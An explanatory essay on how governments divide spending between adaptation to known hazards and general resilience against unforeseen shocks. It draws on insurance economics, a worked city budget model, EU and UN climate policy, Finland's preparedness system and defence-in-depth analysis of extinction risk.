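In *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, Isaac Ehrlich and Gary Becker (1972) distinguished two ways of reducing a risk. Self-protection lowers the chance of a loss, and self-insurance lowers its size. In a coastal town, a higher sea wall is self-protection because it makes flooding less likely, while raised wiring is self-insurance because it reduces the damage when a flood happens.

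Both of those measures are adaptation to floods, so this distinction differs from the one between adaptation and general resilience. But general capacity is mostly self-insurance, because people can rarely lower the chance of an event they haven't thought of, though they can limit the damage by having savings or spare hospital beds.

Cautious people may prefer self-insurance even when both kinds of measure reduce the average loss equally. A family that spends €20,000 on a flood barrier and is flooded anyway ends up €20,000 poorer than if it had done nothing. Spending the money on tiled floors and high sockets instead would have reduced the damage from any flood. Georges Dionne and Louis Eeckhoudt showed in 1985 that a more risk-averse person will always want more self-insurance but may want less self-protection.

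Ehrlich and Becker also asked how ordinary insurance affects these choices. Someone with full cover has less reason to limit the damage. But insurance can encourage self-protection if the insurer charges less when a loss becomes less likely. For example, if a family halves its yearly chance of a €200,000 loss from 2% to 1%, a fair premium falls from €4,000 to €2,000. According to the blog Healthcare Economist, this works only if the insurer can see what the family has done. Otherwise the premium stays the same and the family has little reason to reduce the risk.

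*National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) extended the analysis to whole countries. A country can buy insurance against a hurricane, but the Center for Global Development notes that a catastrophe insurance contract specifies which hazards it covers. A country therefore has to rely largely on its own capacity for a shock that nobody can describe.

### A simple model of the budget

The following model is a made-up illustration. A city faces one known hazard, a flood, with a yearly chance p, and unforeseen shocks with a combined yearly chance q. For simplicity, the flood and any unforeseen shock would do the same amount of damage.

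The city can spend an amount a on specific protection, which reduces only the expected loss from floods, or an amount r on general capacity, which reduces the loss from everything. Each extra euro does less than the one before. If A and B measure how effective the two kinds of spending are, the expected yearly loss is proportional to

e^(−Br) × (pe^(−Aa) + q)

Specific protection is more effective against the hazard it is designed for, so A is larger than B. The city should keep buying it until another euro would save the same amount in either use. That happens when

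Ape^(−Aa) = B(pe^(−Aa) + q)

The left side is the saving from a little more flood protection, and the right side is the saving from a little more general capacity. Solving for a gives

a = ln((A − B)p/(Bq))/A

If the budget is larger than this, the rest should go to general capacity. If it is smaller, all of it should go to flood protection. If the formula gives zero or less, the city should buy no flood protection.

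Suppose the city has €50 million to spend, each shock would cost it €1 billion, and the yearly chance of a flood is 5%. Let A be 1 and B be 0.2 per €10 million spent. The first €10 million of flood protection then reduces the expected loss from floods by 63%, and the first €10 million of general capacity reduces the loss from any shock by 18%.

| Yearly chance of an unforeseen shock (q) | Best spending on flood protection | Best spending on general capacity | Expected yearly loss | Expected yearly loss if all €50 million goes on floods |
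|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | €30 million | €20 million | €8.4 million | €10.3 million |
| 4% | €16 million | €34 million | €25.4 million | €40.3 million |
| 20% | €0 | €50 million | €92.0 million | €200.3 million |

When q is 1%, the first €10 million of flood protection saves €31.6 million a year, compared with €10.9 million for general capacity, so the city should start with floods. Once it has spent €30 million on flood protection, the expected loss from floods is down to €2.5 million a year, while the expected loss from unforeseen shocks is still €10 million. Another €10 million would then save €2.3 million a year if spent on general capacity, but only €1.6 million if spent on flood protection.

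With these values of A and B, the city should stop spending on flood protection when the remaining expected loss from floods is a quarter of the expected loss from unforeseen shocks. This is true whether the original chance of a flood was 5% or 10%, though a city in more danger has to spend more to reach that point.

The model only partly supports Wildavsky's case for general capacity. Unless unforeseen shocks are very common, general capacity becomes the better use of money only after the city has taken the most effective measures against known threats.

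### What if the guess about unforeseen shocks is wrong?

The model's weak point is q, because by definition there is no list of unforeseen shocks from which to calculate their frequency. But the city can check how much worse off a wrong guess at q would leave it.

If the city assumes that q is 1% when the true figure is 4%, it spends too much on floods and its expected loss is 12% higher than necessary. If it assumes 4% when the true figure is 1%, its expected loss is 21% higher. In this example, ignoring unforeseen shocks and spending all €50 million on floods is worse than misjudging q by a factor of four in either direction. The expected loss is then 23% higher than necessary if q is 1% and 59% higher if q is 4%.

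How well general capacity works is nearly as hard to measure, because researchers have seldom followed the same communities through several unrelated shocks. If q is 4% and B is 0.1 instead of 0.2, the best spending on flood protection rises from €16 million to €24 million. A city council that doubts whether its reserves and training would help therefore has a good reason to build more of the wall.

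The model also leaves out the levee effect, in which protection encourages people to move into dangerous areas. It treats the two kinds of spending as separate, so it allocates too little money to measures that reduce both kinds of loss, such as warning services.

### Making decisions with an incomplete list

In standard decision theory, the decision-maker lists every possible state of the world, gives each a probability and chooses the action with the best average result. A person who is unaware of some possibilities can't make a complete list, and can't simply add the missing ones either.

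The Australian economists Simon Grant and John Quiggin argue that such a person can still reason from experience. Someone who has often been surprised, or has watched others overlook things, has good reason to believe that their own list is incomplete. In *Bounded Awareness, Heuristics and the Precautionary Principle*, Grant and Quiggin (2012) use this idea to defend the precautionary principle, the controversial rule that people should avoid actions that might cause serious harm, even without proof that they will. They interpret it as a rule of thumb for people who know they may face unpleasant surprises and can't work out every consequence.

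The same kind of reasoning gives a rough value for q. A city's archivists could count the serious shocks of the past century that were in nobody's plans at the time. If they found four, the best estimate would be 4% a year. But four events is a small sample, consistent with a true chance anywhere from about 1% to 10%. Across that range, the best spending on flood protection in the model falls from €30 million to €7 million. The archivists would also have to decide what people could have foreseen, which is difficult once everyone knows what happened. And the next century may bring more or fewer surprises than the last.

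A precautionary rule can also do harm. In the 1930s, manufacturers began to fill refrigerators with chlorofluorocarbons because these gases did not burn or poison people. Leaks of some older refrigerants, such as sulphur dioxide and methyl chloride, had killed people in their homes. A rule against unfamiliar chemicals might have protected the ozone layer, but it would have kept the poisonous refrigerators in use for longer. A planner might instead use precaution to discard only the plans that a bad surprise would make ruinous, and compare the costs of the others in the usual way. This still takes judgement, since no plan is safe from every surprise.

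The British economist G. L. S. Shackle proposed rating outcomes by how much they would surprise a person, from not at all to completely, instead of by their probability. Degrees of surprise don't have to add up to 100% as probabilities do, so someone who thinks of a new outcome doesn't have to revise the ratings of the others. This makes it easier to leave room for outcomes that nobody has thought of yet. Derbyshire (2026), in *Potential Surprise Theory as a Practical and Theoretical Cornerstone*, recommends Shackle's theory for risk analysis because analysts can use only the knowledge they have at the time. The theory could help a city decide which events to take seriously, but planners can't calculate an average loss from degrees of surprise, so they can't use it to work out how to split €50 million.

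### Can a small chance of catastrophe outweigh everything else?

The model assumes that an unforeseen shock does as much damage as a flood. If the shock does four times as much, a 1% chance of it has the same effect on the budget as a 4% chance of a shock as damaging as a flood. The possible size of the worst shocks therefore matters as much as how often shocks happen, and one influential argument implies it could matter more than anything else.

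Weitzman (2008), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, began with the fact that scientists are unsure how uncertain their estimates of warming should be. Suppose their best estimate of the warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide is 3°C, and the uncertainty follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1°C. The chance of more than 8°C is then about 1 in 3.5 million. But if there is a 10% chance that the true standard deviation is 2°C, that chance rises to about 1 in 1,600. When scientists allow for every plausible standard deviation, the result can be a fat-tailed distribution, like those of flood damages and wildfire sizes.

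Fat tails can make the expected loss infinite. Suppose there is a 1% chance of losing €1 billion, a 0.5% chance of losing €2 billion, a 0.25% chance of losing €4 billion, and so on. Each possibility adds €10 million to the expected loss, and the list never ends. If the chance fell by three quarters each time the loss doubled, the expected loss would be only €20 million.

Real losses are limited because people can't lose more than they have. But in a common economic model of welfare, each further loss hurts more as people approach having nothing, and the harm has no upper limit. Combined with a fat tail, this model implies what Weitzman called the "dismal theorem", that society should be willing to give up almost everything it has to reduce the chance of catastrophe.

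Nordhaus (2010) agreed that cost-benefit analysis breaks down in such a case, but stressed that the theorem holds only if the tail is sufficiently fat and aversion to risk is sufficiently strong. Robert Pindyck (2011) argued that it makes little sense to treat the value of a person's last euro as infinite. Once economists cap that value, the expected loss becomes finite, and a thin-tailed distribution can even justify more spending than a fat-tailed one. The theorem is also of little use when a government faces several possible catastrophes, because the government can't give up almost everything to avoid each of them.

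Weitzman (2011) replied that the basic ideas mattered more than the technical details of the theorem. That seems fair, because a limit on the losses makes the expected loss finite, but its size still depends on where the limit is set, and nobody has evidence for choosing that point. If the list of losses above stops at about €1 trillion, the expected loss is €110 million. If it stops at about €1,000 trillion, the expected loss is €210 million.

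The fat-tail argument is weaker for a city budget than it seems. Fat tails justify more general capacity only if that capacity still works in the largest shocks, and three days of generator fuel would do little in a collapse that lasted for years. Weitzman was also writing about climate change, a known hazard that people can make less likely by cutting emissions. So a fat tail may be a reason to spend more on preventing a particular catastrophe instead of on reserves.

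### The value of keeping a choice open

A city doesn't have to spend its whole budget at once. Suppose it can build a full barrier now for €100 million. Alternatively, it can build foundations for €40 million and spend €80 million more on the upper part later, only if the sea rises enough to require it. The staged version costs €120 million if the city needs the whole barrier and €40 million if it doesn't. If the chance of needing it is π, the average cost is

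40 + 80π

This is less than €100 million as long as π is below 75%. At a 50% chance, for example, the staged barrier costs €80 million on average, so waiting saves €20 million.

The city saves money by learning how far the sea will rise before it decides about the upper part. If it had to decide first, a cautious council would have to build the upper part anyway and would pay €120 million. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, identified the value of such learning in decisions about whether to develop wild land. A government that leaves a valley alone can still build a dam there later, but it can't easily restore the valley once the dam is built. Even a government that doesn't mind risk should therefore count what it might learn by waiting as a benefit of preservation. The OECD calls this "quasi-option value", the value of the information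 gained by delaying an irreversible commitment.

Waiting can also save interest. If the €80 million falls due in 20 years and the city discounts future costs at 4% a year, it is equivalent to about €37 million today. The staged barrier is then cheaper even if the city is certain to need all of it. *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics* (Fisher, 1997) compares Arrow and Fisher's idea with Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck's theory of business investment. Their theory includes the gain from postponing a cost as well as the gain from learning.

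But a city that waits may act too late. Suppose that if the city needs the upper part, there is a 10% chance that it will not finish in time and will suffer a flood costing €300 million. This adds €30 million to the average cost of the staged version when the upper part is needed. Without discounting, the staged version is then cheaper only if the chance of needing the upper part is below about 55%. Because of the risk of acting too late, adaptation pathways depend on good monitoring. Irreversibility can also be a reason to act early. A salt marsh that shelters a coast from waves may be impossible to restore once the sea has drowned it, so a council that waits for better information may lose the chance to save it.

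Money is more flexible before the city spends it on foundations. If the city keeps the €80 million in a fund that it can use for any emergency, the money is general capacity until the city needs it for the barrier. But the city can't count on it for both purposes, because if an epidemic empties the fund just before the sea reaches the trigger level, the barrier will remain unfinished.

### What do governments spend before and after disasters?

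Most disaster funding comes after a disaster. According to *Financing prevention and de-risking investment*, a page from the UN Office for Disaster Risk Reduction, as little as $2 of every $100 of development aid between 2019 and 2023 was mainly for reducing disaster risk. In the same period, 97% of humanitarian aid went to emergency response, relief and rebuilding.

Rich countries can have a similar pattern. According to USAFacts' *How much does FEMA spend on disaster response in the US?*, the Federal Emergency Management Agency's disaster funding averaged $8.28 billion a year from 2021 to 2025. Of this, 68% went to public assistance (which includes clearing debris and repairing infrastructure), 28% to aid for individuals and housing, and 4% to projects to reduce future damage. These figures understate American spending on prevention because other agencies also pay for it. The Army Corps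 of Engineers, for example, builds many of the country's levees.

The main estimate of what developing countries need for climate adaptation comes from the UN Environment Programme's (UNEP) latest Adaptation Gap Report, published on 4 November 2026. Global Issues' *‘The world is not ready’* (2026) gives the report's main figures. Developing countries will need about $305 billion a year by 2035, but international public finance for adaptation came to between $28.2 and $31.7 billion in 2024, about $1 billion more than the year before. Governments agreed in 2025 to aim to triple this finance by 2035. Even if they succeed, UNEP expects it to cover only 20 to 29% of the need after inflation. The estimate also excludes what private companies will need to spend on their own adaptation, which could double it.

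Some governments arrange money in advance, through insurance or loans that pay out after a disaster. The Centre for Disaster Protection's *The State of Pre-Arranged Financing for Disasters* (2025) puts international pre-arranged financing at a record $9.4 billion in 2024, of which low-income countries received less than 7%. The Center for Global Development reports that 1.1% of international crisis finance was pre-arranged in 2022, up from 0.5% in 2017.

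Losses are much larger than any of these sums, though estimates differ widely. UNDRR's *Resilience Pays* (2025) puts direct losses at more than $200 billion a year, and total losses at more than $2.3 trillion including knock-on effects and damage to ecosystems. But Global Issues' *Disasters cost $228 billion in housing losses every year* (October 2026) reported that housing made up 43% of direct losses from cyclones, floods, tsunamis and earthquakes. If housing losses are $228 billion a year, that implies direct losses of about $530 billion.

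Governments may spend a small share on prevention without spending too little, because some good measures are cheap. Whether they should spend more depends on how much another dollar of prevention would save, which few studies have measured. The spending figures also don't separate adaptation from general resilience. A flood wall and a general emergency fund can both count as reducing disaster risk, while money that a government borrows after a disaster is neither adaptation nor general resilience.

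### Why do reserves get so little money?

A common explanation is that voters don't reward politicians for disasters that never happen. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compared presidential election results in more than 3,000 American counties between 1988 and 2004 with federal spending in each county. Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but, on average, did not respond to preparedness spending. Yet the paper estimated that each dollar spent on preparedness prevented more than $7 of damage within one election cycle and about $15 in total.

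They suggested several reasons. Relief often arrives as a payment to a particular household, while the whole county shares the benefit of a levee. Journalists report on rescues more than on drainage work. A levee may also be needed only years after the politician who funded it has left office, and even then nobody can see the damage it prevented.

Gilens, Mendelberg and Short (2024), in *The Politics of Disaster Prevention*, argue that voters do care about prevention. In national surveys, a large majority of Americans wanted more spending on it, even when this meant higher taxes or less money for relief. They also preferred candidates who spent on prevention to candidates who spent on relief. Actual votes also support this, since ballot measures on disaster prevention passed as often as other measures.

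The two findings are compatible if voters like prevention but seldom hear about it. Healy and Malhotra measured election results, not opinions, and voters can't reward a president for a levee they have never heard of. Gilens and colleagues also cite evidence that state legislators wrongly believe their constituents care more about relief than prevention. If voters' lack of awareness is the main problem, politicians could gain votes by publicising what they do to prepare.

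However, support for prevention may not extend to general reserves. Gilens and colleagues asked about disasters related to weather and disease, and a politician can point to a levee and explain its purpose, whereas an emergency stockpile looks like waste in years when nobody uses it. The Los Angeles Times reported in March 2020 that California, starting in 2006, had spent more than $200 million on mobile hospitals and a stockpile that included 2,400 ventilators and 50 million protective masks. During a budget crisis in 2011, the state cut the funding to maintain them, which saved at most $5.8 million a year. By the time COVID-19 arrived, the state had given the ventilators away and the masks had expired.

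## How do governments and laws divide the work?

In most countries an environment ministry writes the climate adaptation plan, while an interior ministry, a civil-protection agency or the prime minister's office prepares for emergencies. In Britain, the environment department writes the National Adaptation Programme, and the Cabinet Office, which coordinates the government's work, keeps a register of national risks. Adaptation planners mostly work from climate projections and look decades ahead. Emergency planners look only a few years ahead but cover hazards of every kind, from floods to cyberattacks. This split resembles the one between adaptation and general resilience, but most emergency planners, like adaptation planners, start from a list of named threats.

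All member countries of the European Environment Agency now have adaptation policies, according to the agency's *Climate resilience in Europe 2025* (2026). The agency still finds gaps in risk assessment, funding and cross-border cooperation, and wants it to be clearer who is responsible for each risk.

### What falls between departments

The European Geosciences Union describes how a long heatwave increases demand for cooling, which strains the electricity grid and can cause power cuts that make more people ill. A health ministry may have a good heat plan that sends people to cooling centres, and an energy ministry may have a good plan for rationing electricity. If neither has read the other's plan, the cooling centres may be among the first buildings to lose power.

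Departments can also count the same reserve twice. Suppose a region has 30 mobile generators. Its hospitals plan to borrow 15 in a blackout, the water company 12 and the phone operators 10. Each plan looks sound on its own, but together they need 37 generators. Nobody will notice the shortfall unless someone adds up the plans or all three organisations need the generators at once.

In the summer of 2026, heat and drought disrupted farming, power generation, shipping and drinking water in Europe at the same time, according to the World Resources Institute's *EU Climate Resilience Framework Sets the Right Direction* (2026). Hans Bruyninckx, the institute's European director, said extreme heat killed around 50,000 people in European cities that summer.

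The Stockholm Environment Institute (2026) uses the term "systemic climate risk" for three overlapping problems. Cascading risks spread from one failure to the next, compounding risks combine several hazards or stresses, and transboundary risks cross borders, as when a failed harvest abroad raises food prices at home. Several laws may apply to each kind of risk. The European Commission's *Managing climate risks* (2024) lists separate EU laws on climate, energy planning, critical infrastructure and health threats, among others, and says that governments could apply them more consistently.

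### Which word do UN negotiators use?

The Bangladeshi climate scientist Saleemul Huq described a similar division over words in PreventionWeb's *The battle over terminology* in 2018. All countries have to agree on every word of a UN climate decision. He wrote that negotiators accepted "adaptation" but not "resilience", which they thought had no agreed meaning, while development banks and aid agencies preferred "resilience".

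The choice of term could be purely political. Huq's research centre was organising a workshop in Washington on adapting coasts to climate change when its hosts warned that US officials could not attend an event with "climate change" in the title. The organisers called it "Building Coastal Resilience" instead, and the officials attended.

Huq somewhat overstated the contrast, because the Paris Agreement had already made strengthening resilience part of its adaptation goal in 2015. The word became more prominent in 2023, when governments meeting in Dubai adopted the UAE Framework for Global Climate Resilience, which sets 11 targets for the adaptation goal. Seven cover subjects such as water, food, health and infrastructure, and four cover the steps of planning, from assessing risks to learning from results. The change of wording therefore doesn't distinguish foreseeable problems from unforeseeable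 ones.

The UN divides the work much as ministries do. Its climate talks deal with adaptation, while a separate agreement, the Sendai Framework of 2015, covers disasters of almost every kind, including epidemics and industrial accidents.

### Do the UN's 59 indicators measure readiness for surprises?

Experts proposed 100 indicators to track progress towards the 11 targets, and governments meeting in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025 adopted a revised list of 59. Countries can choose whether to test them over two years and whether to use them in their national plans and reports. Governments will review the indicators in 2029 together with the whole framework (Hong, 2026, *Parties clash over adaptation finance*).

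None of the 11 targets mentions unforeseen events, so an indicator that follows them closely will mostly measure readiness for climate hazards that countries already know about. Two of the targets could still help countries handle unforeseen events. One calls for every country to have early warning systems for multiple hazards by 2027, and such systems can also carry warnings of other dangers. The other promotes social protection that governments can expand after a shock. When COVID-19 arrived in 2020, Pakistan used its existing system for paying poor households to send emergency cash to about 15 million families. An indicator that counts how many people such a system can reach would therefore measure some general resilience, even though its purpose is to track adaptation.

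Governments could measure general capacity more directly by reporting how many months of food they hold, how many hospital beds they could add in a week or how their staff performed in an unannounced exercise. But a country can score well in an assessment and still cope badly in a crisis, as Bollyky's team found with pandemic preparedness.

The next UN climate conference, COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, settled few of these questions. Delegates approved further work on the indicators, which a technical task force will improve using the results of countries' voluntary tests, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, report that governments also adopted a decision on national adaptation plans, but regard the results as weak. Governments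 failed to reach an overall political agreement, mainly because they disagreed over fossil fuels.

The main dispute over the adaptation goal was about money. Governments aimed to triple adaptation finance by 2035 but still had to agree on the baseline. Developing countries wanted to triple the $40 billion a year that rich countries had promised for 2025, which would make the target $120 billion a year. Tripling what developing countries actually received in 2024 would make it $85 to $95 billion. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that many developing countries criticised the conference for failing to decide on the $120 billion target.

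### The proposed European Climate Resilience Law

On 27 October 2026 the European Commission, which drafts EU laws, proposed a common set of rules for managing climate risk. The introduction to its *European Climate Resilience Law* (2026) describes adaptation as adjusting to the actual or expected climate "in order to strengthen climate resilience". The part about adjusting follows the IPCC's definition. Resilience is therefore the result governments want from adaptation, and the distinction between the two does not depend on whether a problem is predictable.

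The Commission wants a binding law because its 2023 voluntary guidelines had a limited effect. Member states use different assumptions about future warming and assess different parts of the economy, so their plans are hard to compare. The proposal would give them a common warming scenario, more regular risk assessments, named authorities for each risk, a single strategic plan per country and simpler monitoring.

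In the common scenario, the planet warms by 1.5°C by 2030, 2°C by 2050 and 3°C by 2100. Europe is warming faster than the rest of the world, and the Commission expects it to warm by an average of 4 to 5°C if global warming reaches 3°C. tlaconde (2026) points out in *Cadre européen sur la résilience climatique* that France already uses the same global figures.

To work out what 2°C of global warming would mean for a town, French planners look up the year in which each climate model reaches that level, then examine the town's projected climate in the years around it. One model may reach 2°C in 2042 and another in 2058. Comparing the models at the same level of warming removes the differences in how fast they project the planet will warm, though they may still project different amounts of rain for the town.

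A common scenario prevents some mismatches, such as a railway that can withstand 4°C of warming but depends on a power supply designed for 2°C. But if the scenario is too mild, every plan based on it will be too weak. The 3°C figure is a little above the IPCC's central estimate for its intermediate emissions path, so it is moderately cautious but not a worst case.

The proposal deals with this through stress tests. *The EU's climate resilience framework is a positive step* (Cox, Klein and colleagues, 2026) explains that risk assessments would have to test policy options against more adverse projections than the common scenario. They would also have to cover extremes, tipping points and tail risks (unlikely but very damaging outcomes). Some of these outcomes differ from the common scenario in kind as well as degree. For example, if the Atlantic circulation collapsed, northern Europe could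 have harsher winters, and a city that had cut back its heating network because it expected mild ones would be badly prepared.

Cox and colleagues note that national assessments and plans would have to use the common scenario, but public institutions would only be encouraged to take it into account. Even if a national assessment showed that a hospital would overheat at 3°C, the hospital's managers could still design their next building for a cooler climate.

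All these provisions concern events that someone has already foreseen. None of the proposal's five core elements requires a country to keep reserves, hold spare capacity or practise for an unfamiliar emergency. A government could choose to include such measures in its national plan.

The EU has a separate proposal for disaster response and health emergencies. The Council of the EU's *Second partial Presidency Compromise on Cluster 2 of UCPM-HER* (2026), a draft of that proposal, went to a working party on civil protection, while environment ministers expect to debate the climate law. The EU's lawmaking therefore repeats the usual split between ministries.

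### Can a risk have a single owner?

The proposal would require each member state to name the public authorities responsible for each major climate risk ("policy risk owners") and one authority to coordinate its national plan. This should make it harder for departments to leave a problem to one another. Cox and colleagues welcome the idea but object that systemic risks don't fit neatly within single departments. In the heatwave example, the health ministry could own the risk of heatstroke and the energy ministry the risk of blackouts, while nobody owns the risk that a blackout closes the cooling centres.

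Britain's experience supports the objection. The government assigns each risk on its national register to a lead department, and the health department led on pandemics. In July 2024 the public inquiry into COVID-19 concluded that Britain had prepared for the wrong pandemic, because its plans concentrated on influenza. It also found the lead-department system unsuitable for emergencies that affect the whole country. A pandemic closes schools, courts and businesses, which a health department doesn't run. The inquiry recommended that the Cabinet Office take charge of preparing for such emergencies.

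The government's Resilience Action Plan of July 2025 strengthens the Cabinet Office's role but keeps lead departments for individual risks. This may be a reasonable compromise, since a flood is probably handled better with a lead department than without one. But it depends on someone recognising early that an emergency is more than the lead department can handle.

The Stockholm Environment Institute had proposed a more elaborate arrangement to the Commission, with different duties for risk owners at EU, national and sectoral level. The model's name, "three lines", comes from company risk management, where one group manages a risk, a second oversees the first, and a third independently checks that both are doing their jobs. An independent checker might notice the double-counted generators, but only if they could see every department's plan.

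Cox and colleagues also point out that the proposal defines cascading and compounding risks but not transboundary ones, and that it gives little guidance on how to analyse any of them. Member states would have to consult the other member states that their plans significantly affect, including at least their neighbours. That could help two countries that share a river, but it would do little about an export ban on another continent. Cox and colleagues want stronger incentives and enforcement too. They advised the Commission and are pleased that it took up much of their advice, so they aren't neutral, but this makes their remaining objections more credible.

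The World Resources Institute notes that the framework sets indicators instead of legally binding targets. From 2030, the EU's statistical office would collect figures on economic losses attributable to climate change. Such an indicator is useful because it includes losses from events that nobody planned for. But losses over a few years depend heavily on luck, because even a badly prepared country will probably escape a rare flood.

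Funding is another weakness. The Commission estimates that Europe needs to invest around €70 billion a year to adapt its infrastructure and economy, according to its press release in Europalov's *EUs klimaberedskapslov* (2026). The World Resources Institute says the framework relies on existing EU funds, national budgets, private investors and a €30 billion commitment from the European Investment Bank.

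As of early December 2026, the law is only a proposal. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, must agree on a text, and either can propose changes. The public can comment until 31 December, according to PwC Plus' *European climate resilience and risk management*. EPRS's *European integrated framework for climate resilience* (2026), a briefing by the Parliament's researchers, gives 11 December as the provisional date for environment ministers' debate. If the deadlines don't change, the first European risk assessment under the law will be due by 30 June 2028 and the national ones a year later. Before the 2030s, there will be little evidence of whether the law works.

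### Finland plans for functions

Finland's emergency planners start with the vital functions that society needs to keep running. The government's *Security Strategy for Society*, last updated in January 2025, lists seven, including leadership, internal security, essential supplies and public services. Each ministry has to work out how to maintain its part of them in any serious disruption, whatever the cause.

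The National Emergency Supply Agency keeps stocks of grain, fuel, medicines and other goods, and organises exercises with companies. It aims to hold at least six months' worth of grain, enough to cover a year in which supply halves, although two such years in a row would empty the stores. The agency has long depended mainly on a levy on energy, not the annual budget. This has partly protected its stocks from the kind of budget cut that ruined California's stockpile.

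Finnish law sometimes sets standards for functions too. After storms in December 2011 left hundreds of thousands of households without power, parliament passed a law limiting power cuts from storms or snow to six hours in towns and 36 hours elsewhere. Network companies have years to meet these limits. A network designed for a particular wind speed could meet that standard and still leave a village without power for a week. Under the Finnish rule, the company can bury its cables, clear trees or hire more repair crews, as long as it restores power in time. But burying cables is expensive, and customers pay for it through higher charges.

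The evidence that the whole system works is encouraging but limited. In March 2020 Finland could distribute masks from its stockpiles while hospitals in many other countries were running short, but some of the masks were old and there were not enough of them. The agency then agreed to buy about €10 million worth of masks through intermediaries. The first delivery was unsuitable for hospitals, and the agency's director resigned. Finland had few COVID-19 deaths by European standards in the first two years, but so did Norway, whose official commission concluded in 2021 that the government had been poorly prepared. Both countries have sparse populations and high trust, which may have mattered more than the stockpiles.

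Finland's gas network is a better example of general capacity. After Russia stopped supplying gas in May 2022, Finland chartered a floating terminal to import it by ship. In October 2023 a ship's anchor broke the undersea pipeline from Estonia, and the terminal chartered in response to the Russian cutoff kept Finland supplied through the winter. This was a fairly mild test, though, because gas provides only about a twentieth of the country's energy.

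Much of Finland's preparedness system, including shelters with room for 4.8 million of its 5.6 million people, began as preparation for war with its eastern neighbour. Because war could cut off food, fuel, power and communications at once, Finland built reserves that are useful in many other emergencies. A country that mainly fears floods may not build the same reserves, even if it plans just as carefully. Even in Finland, the agriculture and forestry ministry prepares a separate national plan for climate adaptation.

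## Does the distinction hold for catastrophes a civilisation might not survive?

A town that survives a flood can find out which pumps failed and put the new ones somewhere safer. Resilience depends on recovering and then applying such lessons. An irrecoverable catastrophe, meaning human extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation, makes that impossible. Even Wildavsky, who usually preferred resilience, accepted that a society has to anticipate such dangers. In the 1979 letter, he wrote that the balance between anticipation and resilience should depend on how far people trust future generations to choose wisely, but this test does not help if there may be no future generations.

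The argument for anticipating a catastrophe, rather than waiting to learn from the damage, is very strong once someone has identified the danger. Astronomers search for large asteroids, and in 2022 a NASA spacecraft changed the orbit of a small one by crashing into it. But people can't plan for a specific danger they haven't thought of. The counterargument is that a society can only rely on capacities that work whatever the cause when it faces such dangers.

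How much this reply matters depends on how many of the worst dangers are unforeseen. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, concludes that natural threats are extremely unlikely to end humanity, partly because humans have survived them for about 300,000 years. If natural threats had a 1 in 10,000 chance of wiping people out each year, the odds of lasting that long would be about 1 in 10 trillion. That record can't be used to estimate the risk from hazards people have created recently or have yet to create, and the review finds far more uncertainty about those.

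The review also suggests a way to prepare for both kinds. A civilisation that deals well with wars, pandemics and environmental damage should build up resources, cooperation and foresight that it could use against something worse. This is plausible but hard to check, because societies have learned only from crises they survived.

### Defence in depth

*Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) treats anticipation and resilience as parts of one system with three layers. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience stops a global catastrophe from ending in extinction. This meaning of resilience is much narrower than the IPCC's. If a disaster killed half of humanity and the survivors eventually rebuilt, resilience in this sense would have worked.

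A danger causes extinction only if it gets through all three layers. If c is the chance that it gets through prevention, g the chance that it then gets through response, and e the chance that it then gets through resilience, the chance of extinction is

p = c × g × e

As an invented example, suppose a disease that could escape from a laboratory has a 10% chance of causing an outbreak this century, an outbreak has a 20% chance of becoming a global catastrophe, and such a catastrophe has a 5% chance of ending in extinction. The chance of extinction from an outbreak this century is then 0.1 × 0.2 × 0.05, or 0.1%.

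Halving any one of the three chances halves the result. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore advise comparing how many times each can be halved for the same money, instead of how many percentage points it can fall. Cutting c from 10% to 6% reduces the risk of extinction to 0.06%, while cutting e by the same four points, from 5% to 1%, reduces it to 0.02%. For some risks, spending on one layer achieves almost nothing. A large asteroid would be a global catastrophe as soon as it struck, so g is close to 100% and money does more good spent on telescopes and food stores.

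Usually, though, each layer becomes harder to improve as people spend more on it. Suppose the first billion euros spent on any layer halves its failure rate, the second cuts the remaining rate by a quarter and the third by an eighth. Spending three billion on one layer would cut the risk of extinction by about two-thirds, while spending a billion on each of the three would cut it by seven-eighths. With a large enough budget, it usually makes sense to strengthen all three.

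The formula counts only extinction, which biases it towards the last layer. In the example, halving c also halves the chance of an ordinary outbreak and of a global catastrophe, either of which could kill a great many people, while halving e changes neither chance. Anyone who also cares about those deaths has a reason to spend more on prevention than the formula implies.

The layers don't match the distinction between foreseen and unforeseen problems, because a society can also take precautions against dangers it hasn't identified. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give asbestos as an example of harm that many people caused before anyone knew of it. For such cases they recommend regular searches for unknown hazards, and safety rules for any organisation that tries something new and possibly dangerous. A rule that a laboratory must first test a new technique on a small scale, for instance, is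 a form of anticipation, but like a cash reserve it can help without anyone knowing what might go wrong.

### When one shock weakens every layer

Multiplying the three chances understates the risk of extinction if the layers tend to fail together. Suppose there is a 10% chance of a world war this century, and that the war would triple the failure rate of every layer. Laboratories would lose experienced staff, governments would stop sharing information and food stocks would run down. The three chances would then be 30%, 60% and 15%, and the risk of extinction from the disease would be 2.7%, 27 times the peacetime risk.

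Allowing for both possibilities, the overall risk is 0.36%, and three-quarters of it comes from the war. An analyst who averaged each layer's failure rate separately would get 12%, 24% and 6%, and multiply them to get 0.17%, less than half the true figure. This result is too low because the multiplication treats the failures as independent. If prevention has failed, the world is more likely to be at war, so the chance that response also fails rises to 30%, and the chance that resilience then fails too rises to 10%.

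Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call such a war a risk factor because it weakens the defences without necessarily threatening extinction itself. In the example, ruling out the war would reduce the total risk from 0.36% to 0.1%, a larger reduction than halving the failure rate of any single layer would achieve. Preventing the war would also help against dangers nobody has listed.

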